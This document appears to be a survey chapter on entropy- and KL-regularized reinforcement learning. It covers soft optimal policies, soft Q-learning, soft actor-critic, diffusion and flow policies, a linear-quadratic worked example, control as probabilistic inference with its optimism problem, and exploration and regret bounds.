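The soft value of a state depends on how many of its actions lead somewhere good. Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms, each with four doors. Three doors in room A lead to a reward of 1, but only one door in room B does. The other doors give no reward, there is no discounting, and the prior is uniform over rooms and over doors. An ordinary agent values both rooms at 1, because it will pick a good door either way. At α = 0.5, the soft values are 0.88 for A and 0.48 for B, because choosing a good door in A requires a smaller departure from the prior. The soft optimal policy therefore enters A 69% of the time.

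This preference persists as the temperature falls. As α approaches zero, both rooms' soft values approach 1, but the difference between them shrinks in proportion to α, so the odds of entering A approach 3 to 1. A low temperature therefore selects a particular policy from among the ordinary optimal ones. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann exploration, which exponentiates ordinary action values. A Boltzmann agent would enter each room half the time because it only considers randomness at the current step.

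With a uniform prior, a room's soft value depends on the share of its doors that are good, not on how many good doors it has. Adding four useless doors to room A lowers its soft value from 0.88 to 0.61. With an entropy bonus instead, adding the same doors would raise it from 1.57 to 1.65.

*S2AC* (Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues, 2024) builds a continuous version of the problem. An agent starts in the middle of a map with one goal on its right and two on its left. The best reward is the same for all three goals, but the path to the left leaves a choice open for longer, so the optimal policy under an entropy bonus should favour the left. The paper's method did approach the two left-hand goals more often. Soft Q-learning also found all three goals but spread its paths evenly, and soft actor–critic quickly settled on a single goal. Both algorithms aim at the same optimum, so the differences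 come from how they approximate it.

### Soft Q-learning

A computer can solve the soft Bellman equation directly when there are few states and actions. In larger problems the agent does not know the dynamics and needs a neural network to estimate Q\* from experience. With a short list of actions, the change from ordinary Q-learning is small. Schulman and colleagues train the network to move Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times the soft value of the next state. They can compute that soft value exactly because the network outputs a Q-value for each action.

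The same network also defines a policy, since Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]. Schulman and colleagues use this equation to show that, if the agent's actions come from that policy, the gradient of the Q-learning error has two parts. One is the update a policy-gradient method would make to the policy, and the other improves the estimate of V.

Continuous actions raise two difficulties. The sum in the soft value becomes an integral over all actions, and there is no direct way to draw actions from a density proportional to exp(Q/α) when Q is an arbitrary network. Haarnoja and colleagues deal with both by adding a second network, which turns random noise into actions. Their prior is flat, so the penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

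1. The agent feeds the current state and some random noise into the sampling network and takes the action that comes out. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
2. For each next state in a random batch from the memory, the algorithm draws actions from some distribution q, typically 50 of them. It averages exp(Q/α)/q over these actions, and α times the logarithm of the average is its estimate of the soft value.
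3. It adjusts the Q network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the reward plus γ times that estimate. An older copy of the network supplies the estimate, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.
4. It adjusts the sampling network so that its actions follow exp(Q/α) more closely. The rule it uses, Stein variational gradient descent, pushes a group of sampled actions towards higher Q and pushes them away from each other.

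If the sampled actions were not pushed apart, they would gather at a peak of Q. The method would then closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the sampler on a point that can move to any of four symmetrically placed goals. Soft Q-learning produced paths to all four, while DDPG settled on one at random. The method's weak step is estimating the integral. The average in step 2 is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low on average, and with many action dimensions a few samples can dominate the average. Messaoud and colleagues attribute the method's unstable training and poor scaling to the high variance of this estimate.

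### Soft actor–critic

Soft actor–critic avoids the integral by evaluating the policy that the agent currently has, instead of estimating the optimal values directly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, derive it from a two-part procedure that they call soft policy iteration. The evaluation part computes the soft action values of the current policy π by repeatedly applying

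Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

with a′ drawn from π. The improvement part replaces π in each state with the policy from some permitted class, such as Gaussians, that has the smallest KL divergence to the density proportional to exp(Q/α). The normalising constant of that density is unknown, but it does not affect which policy is closest.

Each round leaves every soft action value at least as high as before. The procedure converges to the best policy in the class, which is π\* if the class contains all policies. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) states the theorem for finite action sets. The proof also requires an exact improvement in every state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so a change that improves the policy in one state may worsen it in another. The theorem therefore motivates the deep-learning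 algorithm but does not guarantee that it converges.

Current implementations use five networks, according to *SACn* (2025): a policy, two critics that each estimate Q, and a slowly changing copy of each critic. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from the policy and stores the transition in a memory.
2. For each transition in a random batch, the algorithm draws one action a′ from the current policy in the next state. It takes the lower of the two critic copies' estimates of Q(s′, a′), subtracts α log π(a′|s′), multiplies by γ and adds the reward. Taking the lower estimate counteracts a tendency to overestimate Q.
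3. It moves both critics towards this target.
4. In each state of the batch, it draws an action from the policy and adjusts the policy network to raise Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s).
5. It moves the critic copies a small way towards the critics.

Many implementations also adjust α during training. An algorithm can use a non-uniform prior π₀ by adding α log π₀ wherever it subtracts α log π.

The usual policy is a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the state. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the algorithm passes each sample through a tanh function, which keeps every component of the action between −1 and 1. A uniform prior over that bounded range is a proper distribution, so the algorithm fits the complexity penalty exactly.

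A single Gaussian cannot represent an optimum with separate peaks. If exp(Q/α) has two equal, well-separated Gaussian peaks, a policy that covers only one of them is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the optimum. By the identity for a single decision, it loses only 0.069 units of reward at α = 0.1. Covering both peaks with one wide Gaussian usually loses more, because it puts probability on the poor actions in between. Covering one peak is therefore usually the better choice under this objective, although the agent then behaves in one way instead of two. The first version of soft actor–critic used mixtures of Gaussians, typically two or four, which can cover several peaks.

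Haarnoja and colleagues also tested that first version with the entropy term removed from either the policy update or the value estimates. The term was crucial in the policy update but mattered less in the value estimates, where it could even slow early learning. The preference for states with many good continuations comes from the value estimates, so in this test it contributed less than random action choice in the current state did.

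### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow models can represent optimal policies with several peaks because the distributions they produce can have almost any shape. They start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps, with a network giving the direction of each step.

*Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) gives two reasons why such a policy is difficult to fit into soft actor–critic. The value estimate needs the probability density of each action, but these models produce actions without calculating it. The standard way to train them also requires samples from the target distribution, here exp(Q/α), which the agent is still learning to sample from.

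Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, calculate the density by tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses the space of actions. To train the policy, they sample actions from its current version and weight each by exp(Q/α) divided by its current density. Their error bound gets worse as the current policy moves further from the target, so the method works best when each update is small. In a test on a control problem with a known exact solution, the learned means and covariances came close to the exact ones. Because that solution is Gaussian, the test checks accuracy but not whether the method can represent several peaks.

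Dong and colleagues report that most diffusion-based methods are also slow, needing 10 to 20 steps to generate each action. Their method learns the average direction over a long section of the path, which lets it take a few large steps. Another network estimates the average stretching, which gives the density. On simulated robot benchmarks, including humanoids, the method matched or beat diffusion-based methods with much less training time and much less computing time per action. Other recent methods make different compromises. DIME, for example, replaces the entropy with a lower bound, which becomes loose when there are few steps.

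### A linear-quadratic example

Some continuous problems can be solved exactly by hand. Suppose the state is a number x, such as a cart's distance from its target, and the action u moves it to x + u. The reward at each step is −(x² + u²), so the agent has to balance being off target against the effort of moving. Assume the agent maximises the long-run average per step of reward minus the action-complexity penalty, with no discounting.

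Take a flat prior first, which amounts to an entropy bonus. Guess that the soft value of a state, relative to the long-run average, is −px² plus a constant. Then

Q(x, u) = −x² − u² − p(x + u)² + constant

Completing the square in u turns this into

Q(x, u) = −(1 + p) [ u + px/(1 + p) ]² − [ 1 + p/(1 + p) ] x² + constant

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), so it is a Gaussian with mean −px/(1 + p) and variance α/(2(1 + p)). The guess is consistent if p = 1 + p/(1 + p), or p² = p + 1, which gives p = 1.618. The agent therefore moves by −0.618x on average, and 0.618 is called the gain. The equation for p does not contain the temperature α, so an agent without an entropy bonus has the same gain. The bonus only adds noise, with variance 0.191α.

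The same holds in any number of dimensions, as long as the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) describes the optimum as the ordinary controller plus independent Gaussian noise. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* proves that no other policy, Gaussian or not, does better. Discounting changes the gain (to 0.588 for γ = 0.9 in this example), but it changes the ordinary controller's gain by the same amount.

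A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 has a different effect, because α log π₀(u) then equals −(α/2)u² plus a constant. This adds (α/2)u² to the control cost, so with α = 2 the control cost doubles from u² to 2u². The equation for p becomes p = 1 + 2p/(2 + p), with the solution p = 2, and the gain falls to 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

| Prior | α | Gain | Standard deviation of the noise | Average of x² + u² per step |
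|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary control) | – | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 2 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Flat | 10 | 0.618 | 1.38 | 5.00 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 1.67 |

Under the Gaussian prior the agent corrects errors more slowly but adds less noise, and at these temperatures its average cost is lower than under a flat prior. The noise's standard deviation can never exceed the prior's, which is 1, whereas under a flat prior it grows without limit as α rises. Widening the prior brings the gain back towards 0.618 because it shrinks the extra control cost, which is only 0.01u² with a variance of 100 and α = 2.

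Enami and Kashima (2025), in *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, derive the general form of this result over a fixed number of steps. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) treats a case in which the task itself does not penalize control, so the entire penalty comes from the Gaussian prior. The prior's variance then determines how cautiously the controller acts.

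Enami and Kashima mainly study the case where the prior is optimised along with the policy, as in the mutual-information penalty. They find conditions on the temperature under which the optimal policy is stochastic and depends on the state, and others under which it is deterministic and does not depend on it.

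## Control as probabilistic inference

The soft optimal policy has the same form as a posterior in Bayes' rule. It multiplies the action prior by exp(Q/α), which corresponds to the likelihood, and divides by the normalising constant Z. Researchers in control as inference therefore treat choosing an action as computing a posterior, where the evidence is that the agent's behaviour is optimal.

### Optimality variables and messages

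Levine adds a binary variable O_t to every time step of the decision process. O_t = 1 means that the step was "optimal", which happens with probability

p(O_t = 1|s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)/α)

For this to be a probability, no reward can be positive. If the agent draws its actions from the prior π₀, the posterior probability of a trajectory τ, given that every step was optimal, is

p(τ|O = 1) ∝ p(s₁) Π_t π₀(a_t|s_t) p(s_t+1|s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)/α)

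If the agent acts according to the prior many times and we keep each run with probability exp(total reward/α), the runs we keep follow the posterior distribution.

To get a policy from this, an algorithm computes "backward messages". The message β_t(s, a) is the probability that every step from t onwards is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the prior. The message β_t(s) is its average over the prior:

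β_t(s) = Σ_a π₀(a|s) β_t(s, a)

β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) β_t+1(s′)

The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy, π₀(a|s) β_t(s, a)/β_t(s).

In the earlier choice between two rooms, with α = 0.5 and a uniform prior, three of the four doors in room A are good, but only one of the four in room B is. Subtracting 1 from the final reward makes a good door worth 0 and a bad one −1, so the judge accepts every run that ends at a good door and 13.5% of the others. Room A's message is (3 + 0.135)/4 = 0.78, and room B's is (1 + 3 × 0.135)/4 = 0.35. Of the accepted runs, 69% went through room A, and the soft optimal policy enters room A with the same probability.

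The match is exact because the logarithms of the messages are soft values. If we write V for α log β(s) and Q for α log β(s, a), the first message equation becomes the earlier formula for the soft value of a state. When the dynamics are deterministic, the second becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state. Together these are the undiscounted soft Bellman equation, so in undiscounted problems with deterministic dynamics, the posterior policy is the soft optimal policy.

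The messages themselves satisfy a linear equation because each is a weighted sum of later ones. Ito and Kashima (2024) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* that when the dynamics are deterministic, this linearity does not require Todorov's assumption that the controller directly sets the next state's probabilities.

### Random dynamics

When outcomes are random, taking the logarithm of the second message equation gives

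Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′)/α)

In the soft Bellman equation, the last term is instead the plain average of V(s′). The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never lower than the plain average, and one very good outcome can dominate it even if that outcome is unlikely.

Suppose an agent can choose a certain reward of −10 or a gamble that pays 0 with probability 1% and −20 otherwise, for a mean of −19.8. At α = 1, exact inference gives the gamble a value of log(0.01 + 0.99e⁻²⁰) = −4.6, which is higher than −10. With a uniform prior, the posterior policy therefore chooses the gamble 99.5% of the time and earns −19.76 on average. Choosing each option with equal probability would earn −14.9 on average.

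The posterior goes wrong because it covers outcomes as well as actions. Among the accepted runs in which the agent gambled, only about two in ten million lost. The posterior policy would suit a world where gambles nearly always win, but the agent's gambles win 1% of the time. Levine describes the agent as assuming some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for deviating from the true dynamics. Forcing the gamble to win would diverge from the true odds by log 100, or 4.6 nats, which accounts for the score of −4.6.

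Lowering the temperature makes this worse.

| α | Exact inference's score for the gamble | Probability of gambling, exact posterior | Probability of gambling, soft optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.3 | above 99.99% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | −4.6 | 99.5% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | −9.2 | 60% | 0.7% |
| 5 | −17.9 | 17% | 12% |

As α approaches zero, exact inference comes to judge each action by its best possible outcome.

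Discounting causes the same problem even when the outcome of every action is deterministic. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step, which makes the dynamics random. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth −10. The discounted value is −9 under the soft Bellman equation, but log(0.9e⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ −2.3 under exact inference at α = 1, because the episode might end before the loss occurs.

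### Holding the dynamics at their true values

Levine repairs the method with variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member q of some chosen family of distributions. The family here contains only the trajectory distributions that an agent can actually produce:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Π_t p(s_t+1|s_t, a_t) π(a_t|s_t)

Only the policy π can vary. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm,

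log p(O = 1) = log E_q[ p(τ, O = 1)/q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(τ, O = 1) − log q(τ) ]

The initial state and the true dynamics appear in both terms on the right, so they cancel. What remains is

E_q[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t)/α − log [π(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t)] ) ]

Multiplying the bound by α gives the expected reward minus α times the complexity penalty. The soft optimal policy maximises this bound, also when the dynamics are random.

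In the gamble at α = 1, the left-hand side is −5.3 and the highest achievable bound is −10.7. The gap of 5.4 nats is the KL divergence from the best behaviour the agent can produce to the exact posterior. In most uses of variational inference, such a gap is the approximation error people accept because the exact posterior takes too long to compute. Here the exact posterior is easy to compute but gives a bad policy, so the method works because q is restricted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

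The problem remains when an approximation leaves the dynamics free. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that the dynamics of a "mean-field" family, which treats groups of variables as independent, also tilt towards high-value next states.

The repair replaces the arithmetic mean of the next states' messages with their geometric mean. The gamble's two outcomes have messages of 1 and e⁻²⁰. Weighted by probability, their arithmetic mean is 0.01 and their geometric mean is e⁻¹⁹·⁸, or about 0.0000000025. The geometric mean is not a weighted sum, so the repaired equation is no longer linear.

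### Divergence from a target distribution

Hafner and colleagues reach the same objective without optimality variables. They compare two distributions over an agent's future inputs x and actions a. The actual distribution is the product of the environment's dynamics and the policy. The target distribution describes what the designers would like to happen, and for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning it is proportional to

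Π_t exp(r(x_t)) × p(x_t|past inputs and actions) × π₀(a_t)

Up to a constant, the KL divergence from the actual distribution to this target is

Σ_t ( E[ KL(π‖π₀) ] − E[ r(x_t) ] )

which is the expected action complexity minus the expected reward, with α = 1. Minimising it is the same as maximising the penalised return.

The environment's dynamics are part of both the actual and target distributions, so they cancel. If the target left them out, the divergence would keep an extra term, the negative entropy of the inputs, and minimising the divergence would reward the agent for seeing varied inputs. Suppose one corridor always leads to the same picture and another leads to one of eight equally likely pictures. The corridors are worth the same when the target includes the dynamics, but leaving the dynamics out would make the second worth an extra log 8, or 2.08 nats. Hafner and colleagues conclude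 that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning explores only in the space of actions, and suggest removing the dynamics from the target to add exploration of inputs.

The extra term measures how unpredictable the next input is once the agent has acted. It is zero in a deterministic environment, where removing the dynamics from the target would make no difference. In a random environment, an agent watching a screen of static would keep earning it indefinitely.

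### Ordinary control as inference

Restricting q to deterministic policies can remove the penalty's effect on which policy is best. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, use nearly the same model, with a binary task variable that equals 1 with probability exp(−ηC), where C is the cost of a step and η plays the role of 1/α. They prove that under this restriction, minimising the KL divergence to the posterior is the same as ordinary control with an added cost of −(1/η) log π₀ per step. With a uniform prior over |A| actions, this added cost is (1/η) log|A| for every policy, so over a fixed number of steps the policy that minimises the KL divergence is the one with the lowest expected cost.

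Searching only among deterministic policies is as hard as the original problem, so Rawlik and colleagues also allow random ones and repeat the minimisation, using each result as the next prior. The expected cost falls with every update and converges to the ordinary optimum, provided the first prior allows every action. The penalty disappears at convergence, as it does with a trust region. Their proof also gives a convergence rate. For a task of ten steps with four actions each, starting from a uniform prior with η = 1, the expected cost is within about 0.14 of the optimum after 100 updates.

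They also analyse an algorithm that instead repeats exact inference with the dynamics free. It converges to the policy that minimises −(1/η) log E[exp(−η × total cost)], a known objective for risk-seeking control. In the gamble at η = 1, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 220. When η is small enough, the objective is close to the expected cost, so repeated exact inference can still find a nearly optimal policy.

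### Which inference problem is planning?

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of inference that earlier work had called planning. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as the messages above do. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP picks the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over outcomes, so its plan cannot react to what happens. The paper shows that all of these maximise the same expression with different entropy terms, and that planning needs its own combination of those terms, which leaves out the entropy of the policy.

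Their analysis also puts exact inference and its repair into one formula. With a uniform action prior, and up to a constant, the agent maximises

E_q[total reward] − α × (KL of actions from the prior) − κ × (KL of outcomes from the true dynamics)

where q can now change the outcomes as well as the actions. The number κ is the price of one nat of luck. Exact inference charges α for both kinds of divergence. As κ grows without limit, any change to the dynamics becomes too expensive, and q has to use the true ones. Levine's restriction is therefore the limit of a single family of objectives.

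| α | κ | Result | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Exact posterior | 99.5% |
| 1 | ∞ | Soft optimal policy | 0.006% |
| 0 | 1 | Planning with a risk-seeking objective | 100% |
| 0 | ∞ | Ordinary planning | 0% |

Ito and Kashima vary the same penalty differently, by replacing the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, a family that includes it as a special case and is indexed by a number η (unrelated to the η of Rawlik and colleagues). At α = 1, η = 0 gives the soft optimal policy, and the policy approaches the exact posterior as η falls to −1. Positive values of η make the agent risk-averse; at η = 1 the gamble scores −19.99, slightly below its mean. If the dynamics are deterministic, every value of η gives the same policy.

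The choice of inference matters in practice only when outcomes are random enough. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 synthetic problems small enough to solve exactly. Their approximate planning algorithm chose better actions than exact MAP or exact marginal MAP inference in the most random problems, but the exact methods did better in the least random ones. They also tested the algorithm on six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. It was competitive with the best earlier methods in the four domains that are almost deterministic, and had a clear advantage over a strong marginal MAP planner in the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin.

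Later work uses this result in active inference, a theory in which agents act both to reach preferred observations and to reduce uncertainty. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) adds a "planning correction" that removes the reward for random action choice from the variational objective. In three grid worlds, the full method outperformed versions that lacked either this correction or the information-gathering terms. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) treats the same correction as necessary for planning over policies.

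Nuijten and colleagues credit the correction with penalising plans that rely on lucky outcomes, but it does so only when the dynamics are also held at their true values or κ is large. The agent in the third row of the table has the correction, but with free dynamics and κ = 1 it always gambles.

### Is exp(r) a probability?

Nothing in the environment generates the optimality variables, and the agent never observes them. Levine notes that one can delete them and keep exp(r) as an unnormalised weight on each step, as Ziebart did. This gives the same posterior and allows positive rewards. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar make a similar remark about their task variables in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), but keep the variables because they find them helpful for developing the theory. *DROP* (2024) subtracts a maximum return to keep the probability below 1, but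 this maximum cancels later, so its value never has to be specified.

Subtracting the largest possible reward from every step makes all rewards non-positive. This leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but can change it if they don't. In Murphy's column of cells, moving down three times from cell 1 earns a total of 1 without discounting, and moving up once earns 0. After subtracting 1 from every move, going down earns −2 and going up earns −1, so the best policy now leaves at the top. To keep the problem the same, the agent would have to keep losing 1 per step after the episode ends, until some fixed final time.

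The probability that all steps are optimal is a product over steps, and the exponential is the only increasing function for which this product depends on the total reward alone. Other functions give different policies. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), for the first step. If two actions have rewards of 4 and 2, the exponential gives the better one a probability of 88% at α = 1, and the sigmoid gives it 53%. If the rewards are −2 and −4, the probabilities are 88% and 87%.

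The exponential also causes the optimism. If a judge actually accepted runs with probability exp(r), gambling would maximize the chance of acceptance, since the gamble would be accepted 1% of the time and the sure −10 only 0.005% of the time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a conversion that avoids this, in which the probability that a run counts as a success is its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gamble then succeeds 1% of the time and the sure −10 succeeds 50% of the time. With a fifty-fifty prior, conditioning on success now gives the sure −10 a probability of 98%.

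Russo studies a new policy that imitates the actions in successful runs, where success is a real event such as a correct answer. This imitation never lowers the success rate, even when some of the runs succeeded through luck. The new policy differs from the soft optimal policy because it solves a problem with a limit on the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. This divergence penalizes making rare actions common more heavily than KL divergence does. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the old policy chose each half the time, the new one picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to always picking it. Imitation of real successes has no temperature to adjust, whereas a designer using exp(r/α) with the success rates as rewards could make the choice nearly certain by setting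 α to 0.001.

### Justification or restatement

The inference model reproduces the complexity penalty because its designers built in each part of the penalty. The prior in the model becomes the prior in the penalty, the scale of the exponent becomes the temperature, and the choice of KL divergence produces the log-ratio of policy to prior. Other choices are equally forms of inference, but they lead to risk-seeking control or to ordinary control with no penalty.

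Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, infers a policy instead of a trajectory. Each deterministic policy has a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and the agent draws one policy and keeps to it. Averaging over outcomes before taking the exponential removes the optimism, so for a single decision this method agrees with the soft optimal policy at α = 1. The two can differ when the agent returns to a state, as in one of Tolpin's examples, where one action ends the episode with a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing and has a 50% chance of bringing the agent back to the same choice.

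| Method, α = 1 | Probability of taking the reward |
|---|---|
| Tolpin's posterior over policies | 73% |
| KL penalty with a uniform prior | 65% |
| Entropy bonus | 55% |

An agent with a random policy gets another chance to take the reward each time it returns, whereas one committed to the worthless action repeats it. This makes the worthless action less harmful under the KL penalty. The agent also receives an entropy bonus for each extra choice.

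Inference alone therefore gives no reason to penalise departures from a prior. Someone who already has a reason, such as a real limit on how much information the agent can process, can use the model to derive the policy. The posterior also does not measure what the agent knows, since its spread depends on the temperature and the rewards, not on uncertainty about the environment.

The inference approach is mainly useful for designing algorithms. According to Murphy, it lets an agent learn from other policies' data without using importance-sampling corrections, which can be very noisy. Soft actor–critic and a related method, MPO, are based on this approach.

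Treating control as inference can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. In a restless bandit, an agent chooses among options whose payoffs keep drifting, whether or not it chooses them. The problem is hard because the best choice depends on the state of all the options together. *Not all uncertainty is alike* computes a posterior for each option separately, given that its future is optimal, and compares one number per option. The resulting rule has a closed form, but it solves the inference problem and may not maximise expected reward in the original bandit.

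## Exploration: trying many actions and seeking information

A complexity penalty keeps an agent choosing at random among the actions its prior allows. This helps the agent compare several promising actions and can keep training from settling on one too early. But the penalty does not depend on what the agent knows, so it adds no incentive to try actions whose consequences are uncertain.

### Trying every action

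The soft optimal policy gives some probability to every action that the prior allows, but that probability can be tiny. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, an action's probability is at least its prior probability times exp(−1/α). This factor is 0.37 at α = 1 and 0.000045 at α = 0.1. An ε-greedy agent picks an action uniformly at random on a fixed share ε of its steps, so every action has the same minimum probability, however low its estimated value. The soft policy divides its tries according to estimated value, so it tries clearly bad actions less often, but also good actions whose value it has underestimated.

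In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues tested whether this kind of exploration helps soft Q-learning in two simulated tasks. In one, a swimming snake earns reward for speed in either direction, and a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. The snake learned to swim forwards in every soft Q-learning run, compared with 80% of runs using DDPG, a deterministic method. In the other task, a four-legged robot has to reach a target through a maze with two passages that look identical at first, but a barrier blocks the upper one. The robot found the way through the lower passage in every soft Q-learning run, but in only 60% of the DDPG runs.

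DDPG differs from soft Q-learning in both its objective and the kind of policy it can represent, so these results do not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. The tasks also suit a soft policy, because both options look equally good until the agent has followed one far enough to see a difference. If swimming backwards had a soft value 5 higher than swimming forwards, a soft policy at α = 1 would choose forwards only 0.7% of the time.

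Haarnoja and colleagues also used a random policy as a starting point for later training. They rewarded the four-legged robot for moving fast in any direction on open ground, and soft Q-learning produced a policy that ran in many directions. They then continued training in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped corridor. Over ten random seeds, soft Q-learning with this pretraining learned the new tasks faster than DDPG did from scratch, because the pretrained policy could already run in several directions. Pretraining with DDPG gave a poor starting point because the robot had settled on one arbitrary direction.

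### Settling too early

Policy-gradient methods can get stuck near a deterministic policy even when it is a bad one. Suppose a policy picks the better of two actions with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds θ = log[p/(1 − p)]. If the better action earns Δ more than the other, the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)Δ. With Δ = 1, the slope is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. A policy that almost always picks the worse action therefore improves very slowly, even though it has the most to gain.

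With a complexity penalty and a uniform prior, the slope becomes

p(1 − p)(Δ − αθ)

When p is small, θ is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy back towards the better action. The table shows how long the policy takes to recover if it starts at p = 0.1% and each update adds the exact slope to θ.

| α | Slope at the start | Updates to reach p = 50% | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | about 1,000 | 100% |
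| 0.1 | 0.0017 | about 640 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 0.0079 | about 155 | 73% |

The penalty speeds up the recovery but does not remove the factor p(1 − p), so a nearly deterministic policy still changes slowly. The penalty helps more earlier in training, when it keeps the policy from becoming that certain because of a few misleading samples.

The penalty also changes how training converges. Without a penalty, the probability of the worse action shrinks roughly as 1/t after t updates, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900 updates. With a penalty, each update eventually shrinks the remaining error in θ by a constant fraction, equal to α times p(1 − p) at the final policy. At α = 1 this fraction is about 20%, but the final policy picks the worse action 27% of the time. At α = 0.1 the final policy is nearly deterministic, so the fraction is only about 0.0005%.

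Random choice can also help by smoothing the objective. Suppose a robot earns 1 for any action above 1 and nothing otherwise, and it always chooses 0. A small change to this action doesn't change the reward, so the slope of the expected reward is zero. If the robot adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some of its actions exceed 1, and the expected reward increases with the mean action at a slope of 0.24. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is only 0.000007.

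Smoothing can hide good solutions too. For example, a reward might have two Gaussian peaks, a narrow one with height 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and a broad one with height 0.5 and standard deviation 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the narrow peak to 0.20 and the broad one to 0.49. The noisy policy therefore does better at the broad peak, although the best single action is at the narrow one.

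*Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) gave a policy gradient algorithm the exact gradient in gridworld experiments, removing the estimation noise that people often blame for poor results. Optimisation was still difficult, and adding entropy to the reward led to better solutions overall. This is evidence that entropy helps optimisation even when the algorithm has nothing left to learn about the environment. In high-dimensional tasks, more random policies also made the objective smoother, though the difficulty of optimisation varied between environments.

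### Regret with and without the penalty

Ordinary regret is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than an agent that already knows the best policy. Regularised regret makes the same comparison using reward minus the weighted penalty, so it compares the learning agent with one that follows the soft optimal policy.

An agent can have zero regularised regret and still earn less reward per round, on average, than the best action would give. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the soft optimal policy at α = 0.5 earned 0.851 on average. An agent that follows this policy from the start has zero regularised regret, but after 10,000 rounds it has earned about 1,490 less than an agent that always takes the best action.

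Most of the recent theory bounds regularised regret, often in bandit problems, where the agent's actions earn rewards but don't affect later states. In a contextual bandit, the agent also observes some information before each choice. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that regularised regret in contextual bandits can grow with only the logarithm of the number of rounds T, whereas earlier bounds grew with √T. They also extended the result to Markov decision processes. Their algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the agent knows little about, so the result does not show that the penalty alone is enough for good exploration.

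Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, also used a bonus and worked out the rate almost exactly for a bandit with K actions and no context. When α is above roughly √(K/T), their bound on regularised regret is about (K/α) log² T, and no algorithm can do better than (K/α) log T in the worst case. When α is smaller, the regret grows as √(KT), as it does without a penalty. For 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about α = 0.1.

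The logarithmic rate does not carry over to ordinary reward. With a uniform prior, the soft optimal policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as always taking the best action, which incurs a penalty of α log K per round. It follows that

ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + αT log K

A large α makes the last term grow in proportion to T, while a small α loosens the bound on regularised regret. The best balance is near α = √(K/T), where both terms are of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues also note that logarithmic regularised regret may not imply optimal ordinary regret.

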